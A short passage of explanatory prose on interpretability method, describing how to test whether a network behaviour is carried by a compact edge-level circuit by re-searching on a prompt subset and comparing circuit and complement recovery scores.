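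The next step is to search again on those prompts alone. If a new circuit with 5 per cent of the edges recovers 90 per cent of the behaviour on them, the dataset mixed two compact mechanisms. Suppose instead that the best circuit recovers 50 per cent, its complement recovers the other 50, and other divisions of the network also give scores that add up to 100 per cent. If the largest 5 per cent of the measured effects also add up to about half of the behaviour, the researchers have good evidence that no circuit of this size could do much better on these prompts, at least when the units are edges.
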